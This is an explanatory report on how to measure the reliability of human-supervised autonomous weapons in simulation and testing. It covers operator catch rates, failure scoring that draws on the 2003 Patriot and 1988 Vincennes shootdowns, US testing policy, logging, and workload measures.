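# Measuring the reliability of human-supervised autonomous systems in military scenarios

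## Human-supervised autonomous weapons and what reliability means for them

A human-supervised autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions while a person, the operator, watches and can intervene. Navies and armies have had such weapons for decades, mostly for air defence, where crews have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. The Phalanx gun on American warships can find, track and fire at a missile without waiting for a command, and its crew can stop it. Newer systems use the same arrangement for attack. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and hunt in groups under one person's command, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026).

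The reliability of a human-supervised autonomous weapon depends on how often the weapon and its operator together produce the wrong outcome. Armed forces want to know this before a war, so they measure it in simulators and on test ranges. This is harder than testing an engine because operators behave differently depending on how good the machine is, and a failure rate measured in a simulator may not hold in combat.

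### Who decides to fire

Supervision is tightest with a human "in the loop", who must approve each action the machine proposes before it happens. A human "on the loop" can only stop the machine, which otherwise goes ahead. Some weapons have no operator after launch. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous too.

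Whether the operator must approve an attack or can only stop it determines what happens when the operator is busy elsewhere and does not respond. A weapon that needs approval holds its fire, so a real target may escape, whereas a weapon that needs no approval fires even if it has picked the wrong object.

American policy defines the categories a little differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classifies a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon is "autonomous" if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further help. Operator-supervised weapons such as the Phalanx count as autonomous because they don't need an operator to fire, even though an operator can override them.

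Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on more than the weapon's hardware. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts a human in the loop. An approval may also no longer apply by the time the weapon arrives. Just Security describes a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank hiding nearby. This makes failures hard to count, because a strike on that tank could be classed as either approved or unapproved.

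### Reliability as a probability

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security, defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers express this as the probability that a system does a stated task without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Hours are a suitable unit for an engine, but for a weapon that proposes targets or actions to an operator, the natural unit is the nomination, meaning one such proposal.

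Even a low error rate makes a wrong strike likely over many uses. A system that avoids wrong strikes on 99% of nominations has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 nominations without one. This calculation assumes that errors on different nominations are independent. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once across a force. Errors would then come in clusters, with long error-free periods between them.

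The conditions are the hardest part to state. An autonomous system combines sensor readings, memory, mission and possible actions in so many ways that, according to the same source, nobody could test even a representative sample of them. Random sampling does not solve this, because a sample can be representative only of a known mix of situations, and the mix that a weapon will meet in war is unknown. This is a strong objection to any claim to have found *the* failure rate of a weapon, but it does not rule out measuring the failure rate for a mix of situations that the testers have specified.

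### Why the figure belongs to machine and operator together

An invented example shows how the two combine. A group of drones searches an area and nominates targets. One operator approves or vetoes each nomination, and no drone fires without approval. Three rates describe the pair:

- *m*, the machine error rate, is the share of nominations that are wrong.
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of those wrong nominations that the operator vetoes.
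- *v*, the wrong-veto rate, is the share of correct nominations that the operator vetoes.

A wrong strike happens when the machine makes an error and the operator fails to correct it, which occurs in *m*(1 − *c*) of all nominations. A correct nomination is lost when the operator vetoes it, which occurs in (1 − *m*)*v* of all nominations. Both are joint failures, meaning wrong outcomes after the machine and the operator have each acted.

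Let *m* be 5%, *c* 80% and *v* 4%, all of them invented figures. Wrong strikes then come to 0.05 × 0.20, or 1% of nominations, and lost correct nominations to 0.95 × 0.04, or 3.8%. Per thousand nominations the outcomes are these:

| | Operator approves | Operator vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong (50) | 10 wrong strikes | 40 errors caught |
| Machine right (950) | 912 correct strikes | 38 correct nominations lost |

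A manufacturer who reported only the machine's 5% error rate would tell a commander little about how many wrong strikes to expect. The commander would also learn little about the machine from the 1% rate of wrong strikes alone, because a better machine, wrong on 2% of nominations, would produce the same rate with an operator who caught half its errors.

The operator barely reduces the total number of failures. If the drones carried out every nomination without an operator, they would make 50 wrong strikes per thousand and lose no correct targets. With the operator there are 48 joint failures, because the operator prevents 40 wrong strikes but loses 38 correct targets. An operator lowers the total only if *mc* is greater than (1 − *m*)*v*. With the invented values of *c* and *v*, that requires a machine error rate above roughly 4.8%; below that, the same operator would add more mistakes than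 they removed. The operator might still be well worth having, since few commanders would weigh a lost target as heavily as a strike on the wrong people.

The arithmetic is exact as long as testers measure all three rates in the same conditions. Applying a catch rate measured with one machine to another is riskier, because it assumes that the operator and the machine err independently. The formula also omits real targets that the drones fly past without noticing, because it starts at the nomination. It doesn't count approved missiles that miss, either.

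We can infer little about *c* from a supervisor's presence alone. Sparrow and colleagues cite the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018 while driving itself with a safety driver on board. They also expect a human-machine team's performance to depend heavily on the rules for how and when the two interact, so they want designers to treat those rules as part of the weapon. In the drone example, the rules would include how long a nomination stays on the screen. Changing that time limit could change *c* and *v* even if the drones' software stayed the same, and the old failure rate would then no longer apply.

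### Kinds of test and kinds of simulation

Developmental tests are used to find faults and check the design against its requirements while engineers are still building the system. In operational tests, people similar to the eventual users operate the system in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange, often against a mock enemy.

Simulation comes in three kinds, which differ in what is real:

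- In live simulation, real people use real equipment and only the effects of the weapons are imaginary. Real drones fly over a range, and nobody dies.
- In virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment, as when an operator at a real console judges nominations from drones that exist only in software.
- In constructive simulation the people are simulated as well, and a computer can play through thousands of missions overnight.

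The kind of simulation determines which parts of the formula a trial can measure. A constructive simulation has no operator in it, so its programmers must supply the catch rate and the wrong-veto rate, and the resulting joint failure rate is only as accurate as those two guesses. Virtual and live simulations can measure both rates, but they take up a real person's time for every nomination. Live simulation also needs aircraft, a range and safety staff. Test teams therefore tend to combine the kinds, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists mixed live, virtual and constructive testing among its recommended practices.

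The guidebook describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often incomplete, subjective or untestable, and the department's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also excludes decision aids that take no physical action. It therefore covers drones that nominate targets and then strike them, but not software that only recommends targets to a staff officer, although the same formula would apply to that officer's mistakes.

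### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on such weapons. Its central rule about people is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate because the right level changes with the setting. The rule is also weaker than many people suppose. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the original 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version didn't add either provision.

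The Department of Defense requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification and validation, which are checks that it matches its specification and suits its purpose, and then through realistic developmental and operational tests. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also show that it keeps to the time and area its commander intended and that, if it cannot, it ends the engagement or requests further input from the operator. After the first operational tests, the military keeps collecting data and checks that later changes have not damaged critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets the standards for that data, and the department's 2024 test manual covers the subject in detail.

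Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Before fielding, the officials verify, among other things, that tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions and that the controls and training have been shown to let operators exercise judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects such as missiles. The drones in the invented example wait for human approval and so would be exempt, but the testing rules would still apply to them.

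The directive does not require testers to measure a catch rate, but its definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so a test of the machine alone would miss part of what the department counts as failure. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. It makes one of the under secretaries responsible for overseeing how minimum reliability thresholds are set, and it bases the required standard on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. Officials are to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, so they cannot meet the requirement by never letting it fire. With the invented drones, an operator who vetoed every nomination would prevent all wrong strikes but also lose all 950 correct nominations in every thousand.

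These requirements date from January 2023 and may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September, and to review it every year after that. The order calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also still requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, so it is unclear from the order whether the new test rules would be looser or stricter.

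NATO's rules are much less detailed than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In October 2021 the allies adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence. The principle on reliability calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Its wording is close to that of the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive incorporates. Another principle calls for appropriate interaction between human and machine and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike the directive, the principles do not classify weapons by how much control the operator has, and they do not specify officials who must approve a weapon before a member state fields it.

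## Deciding what counts as a failure

The four outcomes in the drone example cover only nominations that the operator answers. Operators sometimes run out of time, so testers need a third column for nominations that expire. Testers assign each nomination to a row by comparing it with the ground truth, meaning what was really there. In a simulator, they know the ground truth because they set up the scene.

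| | Operator approves | Operator vetoes | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nomination | Missed correction (wrong strike) | Caught error | Expired error (no strike) |
| Correct nomination | Correct strike | Wrong veto (target lost) | Expired target (target lost) |

The last column applies to drones that need approval. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, needs approval in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). If the operator doesn't respond in automatic mode, a wrong nomination counts as a missed correction, because the operator has let the error through, and a correct nomination ends in a correct strike.

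Testers also need to define a correct nomination. A drone may recognise a tank but nominate it when it is outside the area where the commander has allowed attacks. It may also nominate a truck that is alone when the operator approves the attack but next to a school when the drone arrives. Testers can reasonably call a nomination correct if the object was a permitted target at the moment the operator had to answer, and log later changes separately so that they don't blame the operator for something nobody could have seen.

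The table, like the earlier formula, leaves out targets that the drones never nominate. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice from a machine, from errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Targets that are never nominated can lead to errors of omission. Testers have to count these targets separately, using a list of the targets they placed in the scenario.

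A missing answer can be the system's fault rather than the operator's. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses a hypothetical tool that recommends landing orders to air traffic controllers. Its recommendations can fail by changing too often or taking too long to understand. The paper traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects, and shows that one flaw can have opposite effects. A controller who keeps receiving unintelligible advice may start to ignore it, or may follow it blindly. With the drones, a confusing display could produce expired targets under one operator and missed corrections under another. The cell alone doesn't identify the cause, so testers should log a suspected cause beside it.

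### Grading the harm

Testers also need to separate a dead civilian from a short delay. Four grades are enough for the drones:

1. A strike hits friendly forces or civilians.
2. The force loses a vehicle, for example when a drone destroys itself on a decoy.
3. A real target escapes.
4. The strike succeeds, but late.

Failures in the same cell can deserve different grades. A missed correction may kill a family or only waste a drone on an empty shed. A wrong veto usually loses a target, but if the drone nominates the same tank again two minutes later and the operator approves, the only result is a delay. In air defence, a "lost target" may be a missile that goes on to hit a ship. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses separate failure trees for two potentially lethal failures in a ship's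 self-defence: a hostile attack that gets through and an attack on non-hostiles.

Luck complicates grading. If an operator approves a strike on a civilian bus and the missile misses, the only actual loss is the missile. A tester evaluating the decision should still grade it as a hit on civilians, because neither the operator nor the target nomination caused the miss. The tester should also record the actual result, since a commander may want both.

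Adding the grades together hides most of the information. The earlier total of 48 joint failures per thousand nominations, for example, gives a lost target the same weight as a wrong strike. Anyone who wants a single score has to judge how many lost targets are as bad as one wrong strike.

### What to divide by

The same failures can look frequent or rare depending on the denominator. In an invented log, the drones fly 40 missions totaling 100 hours and make 1,200 nominations. Of these nominations, 60 are wrong, and 12 of those 60 end in wrong strikes.

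| Divide 12 wrong strikes by | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 missions | 0.3 per mission | How many wrong strikes should a commander expect from one more mission like these? |
| 100 hours | 0.12 per hour | How much risk does each extra hour of flying add? |
| 1,200 nominations | 1% | How often does a nomination end in a wrong strike? |
| 60 wrong nominations | 20% | How often does a machine error get past the operator? |

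With an average of 0.3 wrong strikes per mission, the share of missions with at least one may be below 30%, because some missions may have several. If wrong strikes occurred independently and at a constant average rate, that share would be about 26% (1 − e^−0.3). The average also depends on the number of nominations per mission. These missions averaged 30, and a mission over a crowded city would probably have more.

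The rate of wrong strikes per nomination is the easiest to lower without making the system more reliable. Suppose the manufacturer reprograms the drones to nominate another 1,200 objects, all obvious enemy tanks, and the operator approves every one. The rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but there are still 12 wrong strikes in 40 missions and the operator still misses 20% of machine errors.

The 20% figure implies a catch rate of 80% only if the operator vetoed the other 48 wrong nominations. If the operator instead vetoed 30 and let 18 expire, the number of wrong strikes would be the same, but the catch rate would be 50%. If the army then switched the drones to fire unless stopped, the same behaviour would produce 30 wrong strikes instead of 12. For drones that need approval, the earlier formula for wrong strikes, *m*(1 − *c*), therefore holds only when the operator answers every wrong nomination.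 When some expire, testers should replace (1 − *c*) with the share of wrong nominations that the operator approves.

After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people disagreed about what to divide that number by. In Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value*, an officer who had led a Patriot task force divided by sorties (flights by single aircraft). More than 15,800 had been flown by mid-April, and the officer said about 99.8% of them had avoided friendly fire. Two shootdowns in 15,800 sorties actually gives about 99.99%. Victoria Samson, an analyst at a Washington think tank, objected to the measure and saw a systemic problem. Hawley divides by engagements instead and gets a failure rate of two in 11, or 18%.

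Both calculations are sound. A pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly near Patriot batteries needs the risk per sortie, although a figure for the whole war also includes flights that never went near one. A crew deciding how much to trust the system's next target needs the share of past engagements that were mistakes.

That share depends heavily on how many enemy targets there were. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid 41,000 coalition sorties. It estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to kill someone. If Iraq had fired 90 such missiles, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements without any improvement in the system.

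The board also counts incidents differently. It lists three cases of friendly fire involving Patriot because it includes an American aircraft that attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. That attack belongs in a study of the air war but not in a failure rate for Patriot and its crews.

### When the operator steps in

When a veto stops a strike, no one can see what the drone would have done next. Evaluators can still use ground truth to determine whether the nomination was right, but not whether the drone would have withdrawn it on its own as it flew closer and got a better picture.

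When an operator takes over the controls, testers can't observe what the machine would have done on its own. If an operator steers a drone away from a power line, for example, the log records a safe flight whether or not the drone would have turned in time. Counting every takeover as a machine failure makes the machine seem less reliable than it is if a nervous operator intervenes unnecessarily, but counting none hides the failures that operators prevented. Testers can only estimate a range for the number of failures that would have occurred without takeovers. The minimum is the number observed, and the maximum is that number plus the number of takeovers. This range assumes that no takeover caused a failure or prevented more than one.

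Replay can narrow the range. Testers restore the simulation to the moment before the operator stepped in, leave out the operator's command and let the drone carry on. The takeover prevented a failure if the drone hits the power line, and was unnecessary if it turns away.

The result of a replay depends on how accurately the saved state copies the original, so that state has to include the drone's memory and software version as well as its position. Some machines also respond differently to the same input, a property that Larwood and colleagues call variability. One replay then shows only one possible outcome, so testers should run many and report the share that end in failure.

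Everyone else in the scene must also be able to react when events change. Simulated civilians can run from an approaching drone if programmed to do so. Recorded video cannot change, so a replay that relies on it becomes less believable the further the drone strays from its original path.

An operator who had not stepped in at that moment might still have done so five seconds later, so a replay with no operator measures only what the machine would have done alone. To find out what the operator and machine would have done together, testers need either a real person at the console again, who may remember the scene, or a model of when people intervene.

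### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for answering had most likely lost power without any warning to the crew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed the rules for self-defence and fired.

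In the scoring table, this is a missed correction of the worst grade. The cause is harder to score because the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it lacked one of the sets of codes for recognising friendly aircraft.

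The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, which is the kind of judgement replay is meant to test. The machine error may therefore have been temporary, with the launch hiding its correction just as a takeover can hide a failure. Whether a tester would have logged a machine error depends on whether the rule scores the computer's first classification or its last.

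Hawley, an engineering psychologist who later led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot operators, describes how the second shootdown grew out of the response to the first. Commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired and shot down a US Navy F-18.

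It is unclear how to classify this case. If testers score what people did, the order was an approval because it released the missile. If they score what people meant, nobody had approved anything, and the weapon fired because nobody objected. Both count as a missed correction, but the first classification suggests training directors to judge tracks better, while the second suggests changing the launcher procedure or the on-screen warning.

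The procedure for the existing missile system was new. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, makes the general point that doctrine and training can lead organisations to use the same technology differently. A failure log should therefore include the procedures in force.

### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft to decide whether to fire. The crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which linked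 its radar to computers and displays, had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate the harm of rejecting a machine's advice, but they overstate what Aegis did when they say it correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in the 1988 investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis correctly reported the altitude and the code, and people had to infer from them that the aircraft was an airliner.

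It is also unclear how much of that output reached the captain, who was making the decision. His air-warfare adviser passed on reports of a descent without checking his own console, which would have shown a climb. The large screen the captain was watching could not display altitude in real time. A tester could score the output as correct at the computer and the adviser's console but missing from the captain's screen.

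The scoring table has no row for this case, because people, rather than Aegis, nominated the target. If testers treat the altitude and code as the machine's output, the crew rejected a correct output, which makes it a wrong veto. With the drones, a wrong veto normally means losing a target, but here it killed 290 people. A scheme for weapons like Aegis therefore needs an extra row for strikes that people initiate. The case also confirms that testers can't judge a failure's severity from its cell in the table.

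The false report of a descent has more than one explanation. The investigators thought that a crew member under stress might have distorted the data to fit an expected attack, or confused range with altitude. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy historian Cox (2018) blames a reused track number, the label that the system gives each aircraft. The system first labelled the airliner 4474, then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. If Cox is right, the system caused part of the failure by reusing the number. The investigators had ruled out one kind of track mix-up, but their timeline includes an operator briefly calling up 4474 when it belonged to something 110 nautical miles away.

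A replay could not have settled the matter. Analysts could use the tapes to reconstruct many of the crew's button presses, but not those of the captain, the air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer. Senior officers disagreed even about whether the correct altitude would have changed the decision. Crowe thought it unlikely, while General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

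The best evidence that a crew could have identified the aircraft correctly comes from the nearby frigate USS Sides. According to Cox, its captain judged the aircraft to be civilian from its climb and its lack of military radar signals, but did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had better information. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, though, so the comparison is not quite fair to the crew of the Vincennes.

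### How the rule assigns the failure

Five plausible scoring rules give different verdicts on the three shootdowns:

| Scoring rule | Tornado | F-18 | Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine fails if its output was false | Machine failure | Machine failure | None, unless the reused track number counts |
| The machine fails only if it departs from its programmed criteria | None | Unclear: interference created the track | None |
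| The operator fails only by breaking a rule or departing from training | None | None, by Hawley's account | None: the Defense Secretary withdrew the only censure |
| The operator fails by not using correct information within reach | Probably none: the battery lacked codes and a full air picture | Operator failure, according to an Army board | Operator failure |
| Any wrong strike is a joint failure | One | One | One |

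The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because it judged there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Testers can show the same bias when they already know how a run ended, which is a good reason to write the scoring rule before the first trial.

Some rules would not count the Tornado shootdown as a failure. The jet fitted the computer's criteria and the crew that fired obeyed their orders, so a tester who counted only departures from the programme or the rules would record no failure, even though two people died. A tester who discarded runs because of faults in outside equipment would also exclude the incident, because the Tornado's transponder was dead.

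It is safer to count the joint failure first and assign causes afterwards. One failure can have several causes, so there may be more causes than failures. The list of causes should include machine, operator, doctrine and "unknown". Even with access to classified briefings and the Army's own investigators, the Defense Science Board often found too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

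## What to record in each simulated trial

A trial here means one nomination, from the moment the drone detects an object to the final outcome. One session at the console contains many trials. Testers who use a simulator can decide beforehand what to save, whereas investigators of the Patriot shootdowns had to work with whatever records had survived. Testers should save more than they expect to need, because repeating a trial for one missing field takes more of an operator's time.

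### The record of one nomination

In the invented record below, a drone mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher and the operator approves the strike. For each field, the last column gives a question that testers could not answer later if that field were missing.

| Field | Example entry (invented) | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Farm truck with two civilians beside it; not a permitted target | Was the nomination wrong? |
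| Sensor input | Saved infrared and video frames from drone 4, at 1.8 km in light rain | Would a later version of the software make the same error on the same images? |
| Machine output and confidence | "Rocket launcher", 0.87, nominated at 14:02:10.0 | Would a higher confidence threshold have prevented the error? |
| Software version | Recognition model 3.2, compressed to fit the drone; simulator 7.1 | Can testers combine this trial with last month's? |
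| Operator's screen | Still image and the label "launcher" from 14:02:11.2, no confidence figure, 20 seconds to answer | Could the operator have caught the error from what was on display? |
| Operator actions | 14:02:13.0 opens image; 14:02:15.5 zooms in; 14:02:19.4 approves | Did the operator check before approving? |
| Operator load | Six drones, three other nominations waiting, five received in the past minute | Does the catch rate fall when requests pile up? |
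| Communications | Delay of 1.2 seconds, 8% of video frames lost | Does the catch rate depend on the quality of the link? |
| Enemy behaviour | Real launcher under netting 400 m away; no jamming | Does the failure rate hold against an enemy who hides or deceives? |
| Outcome | Missed correction; strike on civilians, the most serious grade | How many joint failures were there, and how bad were they? |

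The times are useful only if all the equipment runs on one clock. In this record, the operator approved the strike 9.4 seconds after the drone nominated the target, but 8.2 seconds after the nomination appeared on the screen. A tester who had only the drone's time would count the link's 1.2-second delay as part of the operator's response time.

Testers should save a video of the operator's screen instead of reconstructing the display from the machine's output, because displays omit some of that output. The operator here never saw the confidence figure, just as the captain of the Vincennes had no real-time altitude on his large screen.

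When a drone reports a confidence of 0.87, its actual chance of being right may be higher or lower than 87%. To check, testers can collect the nominations with a confidence close to 0.87 and count how many were correct. If far fewer than 87% were, the drone is overconfident, and showing the figure to operators might persuade them to approve too many nominations. The log should also include objects that the drones examined but did not nominate. Otherwise testers cannot tell whether a drone detected an overlooked tank and rejected it or never detected it.

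The software entry has to identify the exact trained model, because a release number may not be enough. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, warns that developers can get different models by training repeatedly on the same data. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to run on different hardware, and to document the simulation's hardware and software. If the manufacturer updates the drones' software halfway through a series of trials, a failure rate calculated from all the trials doesn't describe either version.

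For systems that an operator can take over, the log should also show whether the operator or the machine had control at each moment. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems describes a safety analysis done before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The analysts found that some procedures for handing control between human and machine were ambiguous. If the aircraft crashed during such a handover, testers without this record could not tell whose command it was following.

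### Logging what happens inside the machine

The guidebook, published in September 2025, is advisory. Its main readers are independent government teams that test systems during development. It covers 13 specific difficulties, from vague requirements to software whose workings nobody can inspect, and suggests methods for each, including performance growth curves and task-based certification.

One of those methods, which the guidebook calls "cognitive instrumentation", is to log the machine's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. In the invented record, the label "rocket launcher" doesn't show why the drone made the error. The cause might be rain on the camera, too few farm trucks in the training data or a mistake in the code, and each needs a different fix. According to the Department of Defense, internal logs can help testers distinguish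 such causes.

Testers need internal logs even when the outputs are correct. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that might brake whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It would stop at every stop sign in a trial, so a log of its outputs would show no errors. An internal log might reveal the problem before the vehicle braked for a red barn. The internal log can also supply the saved state that testers need for a replay.

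Internal logging costs money, can produce more data than testers can analyse and may still leave an AI component's decisions unexplained. It probably works best when the parts of a system exchange information that people can read, such as a list of detected objects or a planned route, because the numbers inside a neural network are much harder to interpret.

Testers also have to secure access early. The guidebook warns that manufacturers may withhold important data as proprietary. The manual therefore tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to models and training data.

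### Measuring the state of the operator

Testers can count an operator's load directly from the log. Workload, the effort the operator puts into handling it, is harder to measure because two people can supervise the same six drones with very different amounts of effort.

The best-known measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a session, the operator gives ratings from 0 to 100 for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A high performance rating means that the operator thinks the session went badly. The operator then compares the six items in pairs, which makes 15 comparisons, and each time picks the item that contributed more to the workload. The score is

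workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15,

where *r* is an item's rating and *w* is the number of times the operator picked it.

Suppose an operator rates the items 80, 10, 90, 40, 70 and 50, in the order above, and picks them 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1 times in the comparisons. The weighted score is 1,110/15, or 74. Many testers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which is about 57 for the same ratings. Two reports could therefore give different workload scores for identical ratings, so each should state which method it used.

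The questionnaire relies on the operator's memory and self-knowledge. A single score for an hour-long session can hide 40 seconds when five nominations arrived together. An operator who approved several wrong nominations without noticing may honestly report an easy session. Asking more often relies less on memory but interrupts the work.

Sensors can continuously track physical signs of an operator's mental effort without interrupting the task. Mental effort tends to widen the pupils and make the intervals between heartbeats more regular. However, pupils also widen in dim light, and heart rhythm changes with speech, movement, caffeine and fear. Testers therefore need steady lighting and a resting measurement for each person. Even then, a reading that indicates hard thinking in a simulator, where nobody is in danger, might indicate fear in combat.

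Testers can also estimate how much attention an operator has to spare by adding a less important task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the nominations are taking up most of the operator's attention. But the extra task adds to the operator's workload, and an operator who concentrates on it may miss errors they would otherwise have caught. It also has to use the same abilities as the main job, since someone struggling to keep up with images may still respond promptly to a tone. A task that is already part of the job, such as answering radio calls, disrupts the trial less.

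Eye tracking can show what the operator looked at before deciding. In the invented record, the operator zoomed in and approved 3.9 seconds later. If the operator never looked at the civilians beside the truck during that time, they probably did not check carefully. Even an operator who looked at the civilians may have missed them, because people can look straight at something without noticing it. A long look can also come from either careful thought or confusion.

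To test whether the operator understands the situation, which none of these measures shows, testers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. They freeze the simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and question the operator, then compare the answers with the simulator's data. The questions cover what the operator has perceived, what it means and what will happen next, a division the guidebook also uses. Testers might ask an operator of the drones which drones have a nomination waiting, which nominated object is closest to civilians and which drone will leave the permitted area first.

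An operator with a low SAGAT score may still make good decisions, because they may look up a fact on the screen instead of memorising it. Operators who expect a freeze may start memorising positions, which can raise their scores. Freezes also give a busy operator a rest. To check whether freezes affect performance, testers can run some sessions without them and compare the catch rates. SAGAT suits simulators best, because testers can't pause real drones in flight.

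Official advice differs on how far to rely on questionnaires. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes surveys as often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. The guidebook recommends more than surveys of users' opinions. Both can be right, because a simulator allows freezes and sensors that would be impractical in many field tests.

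According to the guidebook, measures of human-autonomy teaming are immature because current metrics rely on single-use test cases that do not treat the human and the machine as partners, and because reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex setting. For the drones, the catch rate and the wrong-veto rate are still the most direct evidence of what the operator contributes. Workload and awareness measures can help explain why those rates change.

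### Seeded errors

Testers cannot measure a catch rate unless the machine makes errors. At the invented error rate of 5%, a session of 100 nominations contains about five wrong ones. An operator who catches only half of all errors on average would have about a 19% chance of catching at least four of those five, so one good session is weak evidence that an operator is reliable. If engineers reduced the error rate to 0.1%, testers would need about 50,000 nominations to see 50 errors, which would take nearly 280 hours at three nominations a minute.

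Testers can solve this problem with seeded errors, which are machine errors they put into a trial on purpose. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check whether screeners notice them.

The guidebook recommends giving testers an interface that lets them alter sensor readings, inject software faults or override the machine's control algorithms. If testers add haze to the drone's images, the drone may make an error, with a matching label and confidence figure, or it may still get the answer right. Overriding the output guarantees an error, but a "rocket launcher" label on a clear picture of a cow would be too easy for operators to catch. The Department of Defense cautions that injected events may not capture the complexity of real environments. The machine's own past errors are probably the best source of realistic ones, and testers can show them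 to new operators if they saved the sensor input.
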